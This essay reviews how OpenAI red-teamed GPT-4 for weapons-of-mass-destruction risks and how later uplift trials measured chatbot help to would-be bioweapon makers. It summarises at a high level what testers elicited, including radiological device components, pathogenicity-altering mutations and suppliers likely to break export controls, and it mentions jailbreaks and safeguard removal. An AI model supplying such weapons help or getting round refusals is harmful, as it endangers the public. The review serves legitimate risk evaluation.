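# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2023 report on testing GPT-4 for weapons risks

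## How OpenAI tested GPT-4 for weapons risks and what it found

Multimedia editor Thomas Gaulkin published *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* in the nonprofit Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and write in ordinary language. Before the release, OpenAI asked outside specialists to test whether the model would help someone seeking weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gaulkin described what they found and collected experts' reactions.

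The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was in the news that week. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause would be public and verifiable, and governments would impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. On 29 March, Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in Fortune's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*; the institute's page later showed 31,810. Gaulkin disclosed that the Bulletin's president, Rachel Bronson, had signed.

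The letter had critics on both sides. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that a moratorium was a terrible idea and unworkable without government enforcement. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, complained that the letter added to the hype about AI and distracted from existing harms. Very little of this debate was about weapons. The signatories listed propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. Gaulkin wrote about a danger on which OpenAI had published at least some evidence.

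That evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which came out with the model. A system card is a public document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests for them and the protections added. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, pointed out that such cards normally describe the system's data and algorithms too, but OpenAI's gave no such details. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons for withholding the model's size, its training method and the make-up of its dataset. Outsiders therefore could not check how much weapons-related material GPT-4 had learned from.

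### How the tests worked

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished its main training, and eventually engaged more than 50. They did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its makers learn its weaknesses. Their fields included education, law, fairness, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They worked in rounds, first testing where OpenAI guessed the worst risks lay, then testing again after it added protections.

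The outside experts worked with several versions of GPT-4. A language model is hard to steer right after its initial training on internet text, and the experts found that version of GPT-4 hard to use, so OpenAI's system card focuses on two later versions. GPT-4-early was trained further to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, released to the public on 14 March 2023, had additional training to refuse harmful requests. The experts had access to GPT-4-early and to earlier versions of GPT-4-launch. When the card discusses risks, it often means those of GPT-4-early, because that version shows what GPT-4 can do with few safeguards. But the pages on weapons mostly refer to "the model", so readers cannot tell which version produced which finding.

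Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times. Each expert had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of her interviewees had earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, spread over a dozen subjects that included hate speech, privacy and the labour market. OpenAI did not publish how many of those hours went to weapons, or how many people worked on them. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who looked at military and security uses, told Gaulkin that she had spent about 10 hours testing the model directly, far less than a group seriously pursuing a weapon could have spent.

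OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen testers for their research or professional experience, that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it expected this to affect both what they looked for and how they interpreted the answers. Murgia found one African tester, a lawyer from Nairobi. In the technical report, OpenAI thanks 41 outside testers by name and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. For GPT-4o, a 2024 successor, it used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries. For the weapons question, however, the testers' training matters more than their nationality. OpenAI recruited people who already knew these subjects, and the GPT-4 system card contains no test with people who did not.

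### What the testers got from GPT-4

The weapons findings take up less than two pages, in section 2.6 of the card. The section covers the nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical fields. OpenAI calls all four dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and goods have both legitimate and weapons-related uses. The testers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could give "proliferators" the information they would need to develop, acquire or disperse such weapons.

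OpenAI used NATO's definition of proliferation, which covers attempts by states or others to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport or transfer these weapons, their means of delivery or related material, including precursors. The definition does not affect states' rights and obligations under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is so broad that even an attempt to buy a precursor counts, so a model could assist proliferation in NATO's sense long before it could help anyone finish a weapon. Most of the findings concern these early stages.

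OpenAI says that access to GPT-4 is, on its own, "an insufficient condition for proliferation". Information is only one "ingredient" of a successful weapons effort. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules often make hard to get. But GPT-4 could change the information available to an attacker, especially compared with a search engine.

The testers put the same set of questions to GPT-4 and to traditional search engines, and finished their research sooner with GPT-4. In some cases they saved "several hours" with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key driver of risk was GPT-4's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and compile it in a form non-experts can understand.

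OpenAI published almost nothing that readers could use to judge this result. It did not release the questions, the number of questions or testers, the timings or any accuracy scores. "Several hours" describes some of the cases, and OpenAI gave no average. It also did not say whether the same person researched the same question twice, which would make the second attempt quicker regardless of the tool. Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous testing of GPT-4's speed against other methods, and on the published evidence he was right. It is plausible that specialists found GPT-4 faster, but nobody outside the company could know how much faster or on what sort of question.

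OpenAI judged that GPT-4's answers were most likely to be useful to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training. That sounds plausible, since a trained chemist already knows where to look. But OpenAI recruited specialists for its timed comparison, and a specialist has a fair chance of noticing a wrong answer and discarding it. A novice may not notice, so the comparison is poor support for OpenAI's conclusion about people without training.

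Some of GPT-4's answers gave general background on common routes to these weapons, past attempts that had succeeded, and the usual security measures around dual-use materials. Others came closer to planning an attack. GPT-4 could suggest vulnerable public targets and name the fundamental components of a radiological dispersal device, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

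The two biological and chemical findings are the most likely to alarm readers and the hardest to assess. GPT-4 "readily re-engineered" some biochemical compounds that were already public online, including some that could harm individuals or whole populations. It could also identify mutations that alter pathogenicity, a microbe's capacity to cause disease. OpenAI did not define re-engineering, so it is unclear how much the output added to what was already online. "Alter" can mean either weaken or strengthen. The section reports no laboratory checks of these answers.

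The testers also noted that an attacker could propose a plan for acquiring a weapon and have GPT-4 criticise it. They obtained useful information about facilities for rent, equipment and suppliers, including companies more likely to violate US export restrictions. This is in tension with OpenAI's argument that information alone does not remove obstacles such as export controls. If a model can identify lax suppliers, the information it provides can also make materials easier to get. How much easier depends on whether the tips were correct, and OpenAI published no figures on that.

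### Where GPT-4 fell short

The testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. That finding fits poorly with Murgia's account, in which a chemist on the team used added tools to get GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. The limit is also less reassuring than it seems, because the known agents are dangerous enough.

More importantly, GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use or proposed things that would not work in practice. Some contained factual errors that could delay an attacker or wreck the attempt. According to a footnote, GPT-4 repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. When testers asked for multi-step instructions for a radiological device or a biochemical compound, the answers were more likely to be vague or wrong, and the wrong ones often looked convincing.

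This result probably differs from the search-engine comparison, where GPT-4 was faster and no less accurate, because the two involved different tasks. GPT-4 seems to have been good at finding and summarising public facts, which takes only a short answer. It was poor at giving procedures, which require long answers in which every step has to be right. This explanation is a guess, though a natural one, because OpenAI did not spell it out and gave no error rate for either kind of question.

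OpenAI stated that the team also did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to build such weapons. The testers assessed what the model could produce. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people want such weapons, how many of them would turn to a chatbot, and how many would overcome the remaining obstacles.

Readers could not form their own view from examples either, because Section 2.6 includes only one exchange. In it, a tester asks where to find the published genetic sequences of a toxin, and GPT-4-launch names a large public database. OpenAI says in the caption that this information is available online and too unspecific for recreating a dual-use substance. Gaulkin quoted a tweet by Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI research scientist credited with the non-proliferation testing, who explained that the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad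 actors. That is a sound reason for withholding the answers, but not the number of questions or the average time saved, since those figures would not help an attacker.

### The protections OpenAI added

OpenAI's main tool for making GPT-4 safer was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers write examples of good answers and rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst. A separate reward model learns to predict those rankings. Further training then pushes GPT-4 towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the trainers are told to prefer refusals when ranking answers to certain requests, GPT-4 learns to refuse those requests.

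If the instructions to trainers are incomplete, the model may still give harmful answers after this training, and it may also start refusing harmless questions. OpenAI therefore added what it calls rule-based reward models, each of which is GPT-4 itself, set up to grade answers. It reads an answer, usually along with the request, and uses a written rubric to sort it into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. Training then rewarded the model for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering those it knew to be safe.

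OpenAI used the red team's prompts as training material and gathered extra data to make GPT-4 refuse requests for ways to synthesize dangerous chemicals. In its technical report, OpenAI shows one such request. GPT-4-early responded with steps, which OpenAI redacted, while the March 14 version declined. The company also uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to find content that breaks its usage policies. Users who keep asking for such content can get a warning, a suspension or, in severe cases, a ban.

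It is unknown how well these protections worked for weapons. OpenAI's best-known figure, which it attributes on its product page to internal evaluations, is that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That category covers much more than weapons, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for them. Because the comparison is with an older model, it also doesn't show how much the protections improved GPT-4-launch over GPT-4-early. The 82% is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had hypothetically answered half of the forbidden requests, GPT-4 would still have answered 9 in every 100. The most relevant evidence is testimony from Lauren Kahn and other security testers, who told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over the months of testing.

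Nearly all of these measures changed GPT-4's behaviour after its initial training. The only data filter OpenAI lists among its mitigations removed inappropriate erotic text, though the system card also mentions removing personal information where feasible. It describes no filter for weapons-related science. OpenAI acknowledged that later training can change how a model behaves but that capabilities acquired earlier "remain latent", and that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, still worked at launch.

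## What the article reported and where its experts differed

Gaulkin's article combines a reading of OpenAI's pages on weapons with interviews. He called the system card "unusually explicit" and suggested that no Silicon Valley company had previously cited NATO's definition of WMD proliferation in a product announcement. He found the listed capabilities disquieting even when described in general terms. Most of his interviewees were calmer about GPT-4 itself, though for different reasons, and several worried more about what might come after it.

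### Who was speaking

Lauren Kahn, the only outside tester the article quotes, studies how AI could raise or lower the risk of unintended conflict between countries. She worked mostly with what she called the "non-safety" version, presumably GPT-4-early, so refusals would rarely have kept her from seeing what the model could do. She looked at whether GPT-4 could help with disinformation, hacking and data poisoning, which means feeding a military system corrupted data so that it malfunctions.

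Lauren Kahn's work at the Council on Foreign Relations was on defence innovation and how new technologies affect international security, according to Lawfare's contributor profile *Lauren Kahn*. The caption under her photograph lists her among researchers with expertise in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, though her work there was not in laboratory biology or chemistry. Her background is good for judging how armies might misuse a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot's chemistry is right.

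It is hard to find out who checked the chemistry. Gaulkin wrote that other testers were experts in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, but he did not name them. None of the testers he contacted would describe specific tests, so the article contains no first-hand account of the tests its headline is about. OpenAI's acknowledgements list the testers' names without their fields or tasks. The list includes Kahn and Andrew White, whom Murgia identified as a computational chemist. White is the only chemist among the 14 testers whose specialities she gave, and none of the others was a biologist or a nuclear specialist.

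John Burden, Yong-Bee Lim and Ian Stewart do not appear in the acknowledgements. This does not prove that they took no part in the testing, since OpenAI did not name every tester, but Gaulkin presents them as commentators, and Burden described the testing as other people's work. OpenAI does cite a paper Burden co-wrote about harms from increasingly autonomous AI systems, in a section of the card unrelated to weapons.

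Burden was a research associate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and has a doctorate in computer science. He studies how to evaluate what AI systems can do and how that relates to risk, according to his CSER staff profile, *John Burden*. He was well placed to judge OpenAI's testing, but less so to judge what stops people from making weapons. Lim was deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks. Stewart ran the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS).

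Sarah Shoker probably knew more than any of the article's experts. She led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, and her red-teaming role there also covered humanitarian law and national security, according to Lawfare's profile, *Sarah Shoker*. But the OpenAI researchers who had run the weapons tests were unavailable for comment, so Gaulkin could quote only one of her tweets. She left the company in June 2025, according to her post, which the news site Techmeme listed under *Frontier AI labs' policies around military use of their AI tools are incoherent*.

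### Whether information is the obstacle

Kahn looked for anything that would make GPT-4 much more dangerous than Google and did not find it. She told Gaulkin that malicious people exist anyway and that GPT-4 is "just another tool for them to use". She found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but neither scary nor very convincing. She also doubted that the model, by itself, would dramatically help individuals get round export controls or reach privileged knowledge. If she was right, GPT-4 would help an attacker get much the same results faster. However, OpenAI's testers obtained tips from the model about companies more likely to violate export controls, which is some evidence against her view.

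Two weeks later Kahn sounded less relaxed. She told Murgia that when she began to examine how GPT-4 might be used against military computer systems, she "wasn't expecting it to be quite such a detailed how-to". This is compatible with her earlier remark, which was her overall verdict on weapons, because here she was describing her surprise at the start of her work on cyberattacks. She had mentioned the level of detail to Gaulkin too. Detailed instructions may also add little for a competent hacker. The cybersecurity specialists whom OpenAI hired found that GPT-4 was poor at building working exploits, and OpenAI judged it no improvement on existing tools for reconnaissance or for exploiting vulnerabilities. Still, Kahn got more detail than she expected in a field close to her own, so her calm about pathogens and nerve agents, which she had not tested, deserves less weight.

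Lim was pleased that OpenAI had described information as only one ingredient of a successful weapons effort. But he saw no sign of the scientific steps that follow acquiring materials, including research, development, optimisation and distribution. If most attempts fail at those steps, a better search tool does not reduce the main difficulty.

If Lim had not used GPT-4, he was judging it from a document in which OpenAI had deliberately included almost no weapons examples. The absence of scientific steps from that document is weak evidence that GPT-4 could not produce them. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was unreliable at multi-step instructions better supports his view.

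Burden also doubted that "the doing-the-research bit" was the biggest roadblock. He did not think GPT-4 would make bad actors more likely to act on their intentions, but he worried that it could "cut out research time". These views are in some tension, because saving time on a stage that isn't the bottleneck doesn't help much. Suppose a group needs two years for an attack and spends three months of that time reading. A model that halves the reading time shortens the project from 24 months to 22 and a half, but if the group was going to fail in the laboratory, it still will. The saving would matter far more if the reading were what made people give up.

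OpenAI's account of the risk emphasized that GPT-4 could make obscure information clear to non-experts, as well as save them time. Someone who could never have made sense of a stack of technical papers could now have them explained. OpenAI agreed with Lim that information alone was not enough to make a weapon. They differed less over the facts than over whether to worry about people who get stuck trying to understand the science or people who understand it but cannot carry it out.

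In a later Bulletin article, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argued Lim's side more fully. They wrote that much or all of what a chatbot offers on biological weapons is already available to anyone with above-average search skills. Living organisms evolve and react to small changes in handling, so using them as weapons requires long trial and error. People develop tacit knowledge this way, which is practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. Lentzos and colleagues considered acquiring this skill a greater barrier than obtaining the material. They also argued that if such weapons were easy to make, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded, whereas violent groups have managed only basic attacks, such as a cult's contamination of salad bars with salmonella.

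This argument is strong for sophisticated biological weapons but weaker elsewhere, as they partly concede. They make an exception for some simpler pathogens, and they contrast living organisms with nuclear materials, whose physical properties are predictable. The phrase "above average search capabilities" also excludes many of the people OpenAI had in mind, and the historical record comes from people who had no chatbot to consult when an experiment failed.

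Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that some steps in creating a bioweapon involve knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already fill in some of them. Semafor quoted him in a report on OpenAI's later finding that GPT-4 made creating a bioweapon only slightly easier. If he is right, Lim and Burden separated information from practical ability too sharply, because a model that could diagnose a failed experiment would help with the practical work they thought it wouldn't affect.

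### Plug-ins, leaks and other developers

Stewart worried mostly about systems other than the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had just released plug-ins, add-ons that let ChatGPT search live websites or consult new datasets. He told Gaulkin that connecting ChatGPT to the internet could lead to "live shopping lists for weapons". A model that relies on its training data may recommend a supplier that closed years ago, whereas a connected one can check whether the supplier is still open. Kahn was calmer but partly agreed. She limited her reassurance to GPT-4 "as it stands by itself" and thought the question worth revisiting if the technology changed significantly or people attached it to other systems.

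Gaulkin could not find out whether any of the weapons testers had used the new plug-ins. But he mentioned a tester who had linked GPT-4 to other tools for a chemistry task, so OpenAI had at least begun to look at such combinations. The company told Murgia that it had tested plug-ins before launching them.

Gaulkin also asked what would happen if the version of GPT-4 without safety training became public, as had recently happened with a model from Meta. "Then all bets are off," Burden replied, explaining that anyone with enough money could fine-tune it, or train it further, on material such as more chemistry or a particular person's schedule. The tests could not measure the effect of this, because OpenAI had excluded custom fine-tuning from the scope of the system card.

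Burden's alarm about a leak seems hard to reconcile with his doubt that research is the main roadblock. If attackers are not held back by a lack of information, a leaked model that supplies it should not change everything. He could answer that a fine-tuned model might provide information that ordinary searches miss, and that nobody would be monitoring its use. But the first part of that answer holds only if the extra information is good enough to overcome practical obstacles, which was the point in dispute.

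Stewart and Burden both worried that other language models would arrive without the safeguards OpenAI was putting in place, which Stewart called his "bigger concern." Training one company's product to refuse dangerous requests doesn't make a competitor's product safer. Burden thought the biggest risk at the time was that a bad actor, possibly a state, would use AI directly to work out harmful synthetic compounds. A state that did this would have its own scientists, so the worry about a chatbot explaining difficult papers to amateurs would hardly apply.

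All of this was conjecture in March 2023. Stewart wrote of what "could" happen, and neither he nor Burden offered a measurement. But they identified a real limit of the exercise, which was that a reassuring result for a chatbot on its own would not carry over to the same model with live search, new training data and no safeguards.

### What Gaulkin left out

Gaulkin quoted the weapons section accurately but ended his quotations in unfortunate places. The first long one lists some of GPT-4's most alarming capabilities, ending with the mutations that alter pathogenicity. It stops just before the sentence in which OpenAI wrote that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The article also omits the paragraph on GPT-4's vague and mistaken answers. Readers needed those passages at least as much as the list to judge how worried to be.

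Gaulkin's second long quotation, on facility rentals and companies more likely to break export rules, also stops a sentence early. The sentence he dropped is a warning that attackers might benefit from combining GPT-4 with internet browsing and open-source tools. Including it would have made the article more alarming and supported Stewart's point, so there is no sign that he chose quotations only to frighten readers. But the omissions still leave readers with an exaggerated idea of what GPT-4 could do unaided, which Kahn's and Lim's comments only partly correct.

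Gaulkin also misattributed the conclusion about a "key risk driver" to the experts who had evaluated the model. In the card, it begins "We therefore conclude", and "we" is OpenAI. The company drew the conclusion from the testers' observations, and the testers may not have agreed with it.

The article also omits an informal comparison in which OpenAI's testers sometimes saved hours by using GPT-4 instead of a search engine. This comparison does not contradict Gaulkin's remark that there had been no rigorous testing of the model's speed. The remark comes in a passage about Kahn and may refer only to her work. Even if it refers to the whole exercise, it is consistent with OpenAI's account, which does not describe a rigorous comparison. That would have required the organisers to fix the questions beforehand, assign similar people to each tool at random, time them all, and have the answers marked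 by someone who did not know which tool had produced them. An informal trial can show that some people saved hours on some questions, but not how much time others would save. Gaulkin should still have mentioned it, because readers could easily conclude that nobody had compared the tools at all.

### How much OpenAI should have published

OpenAI gave few weapons examples, which Shoker had attributed to the risk of informing bad actors, but Burden still thought the company had done unusually well. He had seen policy papers discuss such risks as a future possibility, but could not recall another actual system whose developers had written paragraphs about what they had tried and, "at a very high level", how it could go wrong. He took the publication as a sign that OpenAI was serious.

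He also warned that internal testing can put pressure on organisations to "shove things under the rug". He did not accuse OpenAI of doing so, but the company recruited the testers, interpreted their results and decided which of them to publish. Shoker's reason for withholding findings may be sincere, but readers outside the company cannot tell whether a finding was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

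Burden praised OpenAI in 2023 for the breadth of its testing, but he later took a harsher view of testing in general. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) called the prevalent methods "fundamentally inadequate" and urged researchers to learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long experience of assessing intelligence across species. The two views are compatible because a company can be unusually open about tests that are not very good.

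Kahn thought the exercise was worthwhile mainly because it got technologists and policymakers talking. She called it exploratory, and OpenAI described it in much the same way. She said she was always telling people, "We're not at Terminator." Burden, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, was less optimistic but agreed that experts should be involved before a company releases something like GPT-4 to the public.

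Stewart wanted specialists in his field to use language models as well as worry about them, and suggested nuclear safety monitoring as one possible application. In a paper on language models and weapons of mass destruction, his centre (CNS 2024) described staff research on how the models might serve both proliferation and efforts to prevent it, and sought contact with companies and regulators. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker (2023) and other workshop participants proposed practices, including system cards and collaborative red teaming, that could lower the risk of conflict between states by making their use of AI easier to understand.

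### What evidence could settle

Readers cannot tell from interviews whether OpenAI held back embarrassing results or how many people want such weapons. Two of the disagreements, however, can be studied through experiment and observation.

The experts differed partly on whether a model adds much to what a search engine already offers. Bakker (2026) calls this added ability harmful capability uplift, the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools enable. Researchers can estimate it by giving comparable people the same task, some with a model and some without. Kahn's view implies a small difference, while OpenAI's implies a larger one for people without scientific training, at least when the task is to find and understand information. Addressing Lim's doubt would require a further test of whether any such advantage carries over to laboratory work.

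The other question is whether the danger comes less from the model itself than from people connecting tools to it or removing its safeguards, and from developers who never add any. Researchers can compare a model before and after giving it tools or retraining it, and companies can look at what their users try to do. Stewart and Burden would expect added tools and retraining to matter more than anything OpenAI's testers had found in the chatbot alone.

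## Whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than a search engine

When OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with search engines in 2023, they noted the hours it saved. But saving time does not necessarily make an attacker more likely to succeed. In a hypothetical 500-hour project, a chatbot that saved 10 hours would let the attacker finish only 2% sooner, whether or not the project succeeded.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the project has three stages. The attacker has a 0.5 chance of working out what to do, a 0.1 chance of making the material and a 0.1 chance of using it effectively. All three must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%. If a chatbot's explanations raise the first chance to 0.9, the overall chance nearly doubles to 0.9%, even if they save no time. But someone who already understands the science might start at 0.95, and perfect explanations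 would then raise the overall chance only from 0.95% to 1%.

Help with a stage that succeeds with chance p can multiply an attacker's overall chance of success by at most 1/p. If the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at the reading and a 10% chance at each practical stage, help with the reading can at most double the overall chance, while help with one practical stage could multiply it by up to ten. A trial therefore has to specify who is using the model and which stage it tests.

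### Planning an attack with the models of 2023

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published one of the first controlled comparisons. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams used two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

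The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan counted as satisfactory.

Only four teams worked without a chatbot, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the trial was partly a test of refusals. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15, even with a chatbot. A third added team, skilled at getting around refusals, scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this mostly to its careful reading of scientific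 papers. The team also skipped the group review that had lowered the other teams' scores.

In the Bulletin, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND had studied only written plans, so its public claim that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group was too strong. He was right, and even about plans, RAND could only say that it had found no difference.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial the same month. Fifty participants had biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and another fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used the internet alone, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. Everyone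 did five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI found no evidence that it saved either group time. This differs from the 2023 testers' experience, but OpenAI's tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so nobody could have saved hours.

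OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, which started an argument. Twenty tests on pure noise should produce about one result that passes the usual 5% threshold. To guard against such false positives, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It had tested every measure on every task for both groups, so each difference had to meet a very strict threshold. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

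Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons and report whichever one works. OpenAI's obvious question from the start was whether a model makes people more accurate. His argument seems correct, and OpenAI should have led with the result it put in the footnote.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which happens 1 time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every one. He also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, against 1 of 25 without it. But if those five high scorers had been divided between the two groups at random, at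 least four would have ended up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts a little. Nobody knows whether a gain of 0.88 points matters, since OpenAI could not say what score would make someone dangerous. The scoring also left out some information because, as Walsh observed, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even if they had those right.

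Lauren Kahn's view that GPT-4 was just another tool fits these two trials fairly well, as neither found a large advantage over the internet. OpenAI's 2023 judgment that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training fits less well, because the students gained less than the experts. However, the students also spent time trying to get past refusals that the experts never saw, so the trial cannot separate the effect of training from that of safeguards.

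### Written tests with the models of 2025

Later models did better in tests of written planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

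*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But in groups this small, as in RAND's teams, one or two unusually able people can change the result.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test, in which they gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They compared those who had several leading models with those who had only the internet. They reported that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

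On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts who had used the internet without a model, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that many people did not know how to use them well. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

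This is much stronger evidence of uplift than RAND or OpenAI had found, but it has weaknesses. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without a model. They all knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online.

The exception was a long virology problem, on which the internet-only group scored 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed the models' advantage by giving all participants the most important scientific paper in advance. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from helping people find the right source. This evidence is only suggestive, because the organisers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer.

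Kahn told Gaulkin that her question would need revisiting if the technology changed significantly. By 2025 it had, and "just another tool" no longer accurately described the help a model gave a novice on written problems.

### What happened in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an advantage carries over to practical work, which Yong-Bee Lim had doubted. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, half of them from biological fields, spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

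Of the 153 participants, 77 were chosen at random to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or told them which materials to pick, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

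The trial had too few successes to show much about the whole sequence. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to models multiplying them by more than two and a half. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds almost two-thirds of the time.

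The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. They decided to do this after seeing how few people had finished, so the pooled result deserves less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance. Their statistical model estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task using the internet alone, the best guess is that about 28% would complete it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The statistical model puts the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

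The 1.42 applies to a single task. For the core sequence, the same model's estimate is only 1.32, again with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect, so it would be wrong to cube 1.42 and claim nearly threefold uplift.

Some of the smaller results are more informative. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further on average through the other tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On the DNA task, they asked for their first materials earlier but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents.

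John Burden had worried that GPT-4 could "cut out research time", but he doubted that research was the main obstacle. The DNA task results fit both views, since novices using the model started sooner but made the same mistakes as those without it. The cell-growing task is a counterexample, because model users were faster and probably more successful.

### Why good answers may not produce good laboratory work

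The novices in these two 2026 studies used models of roughly the same generation, but Zhang's participants became more than three times as accurate, while Hong's finished the core sequence no more often. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats this difference as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Hong and colleagues suggest that tests written by experts make the models look more useful than they are, because novices may not know what to ask or notice a bad answer. This helps explain why a model with an excellent test score can be of little help in the laboratory, but it can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Zhang's participants were also novices.

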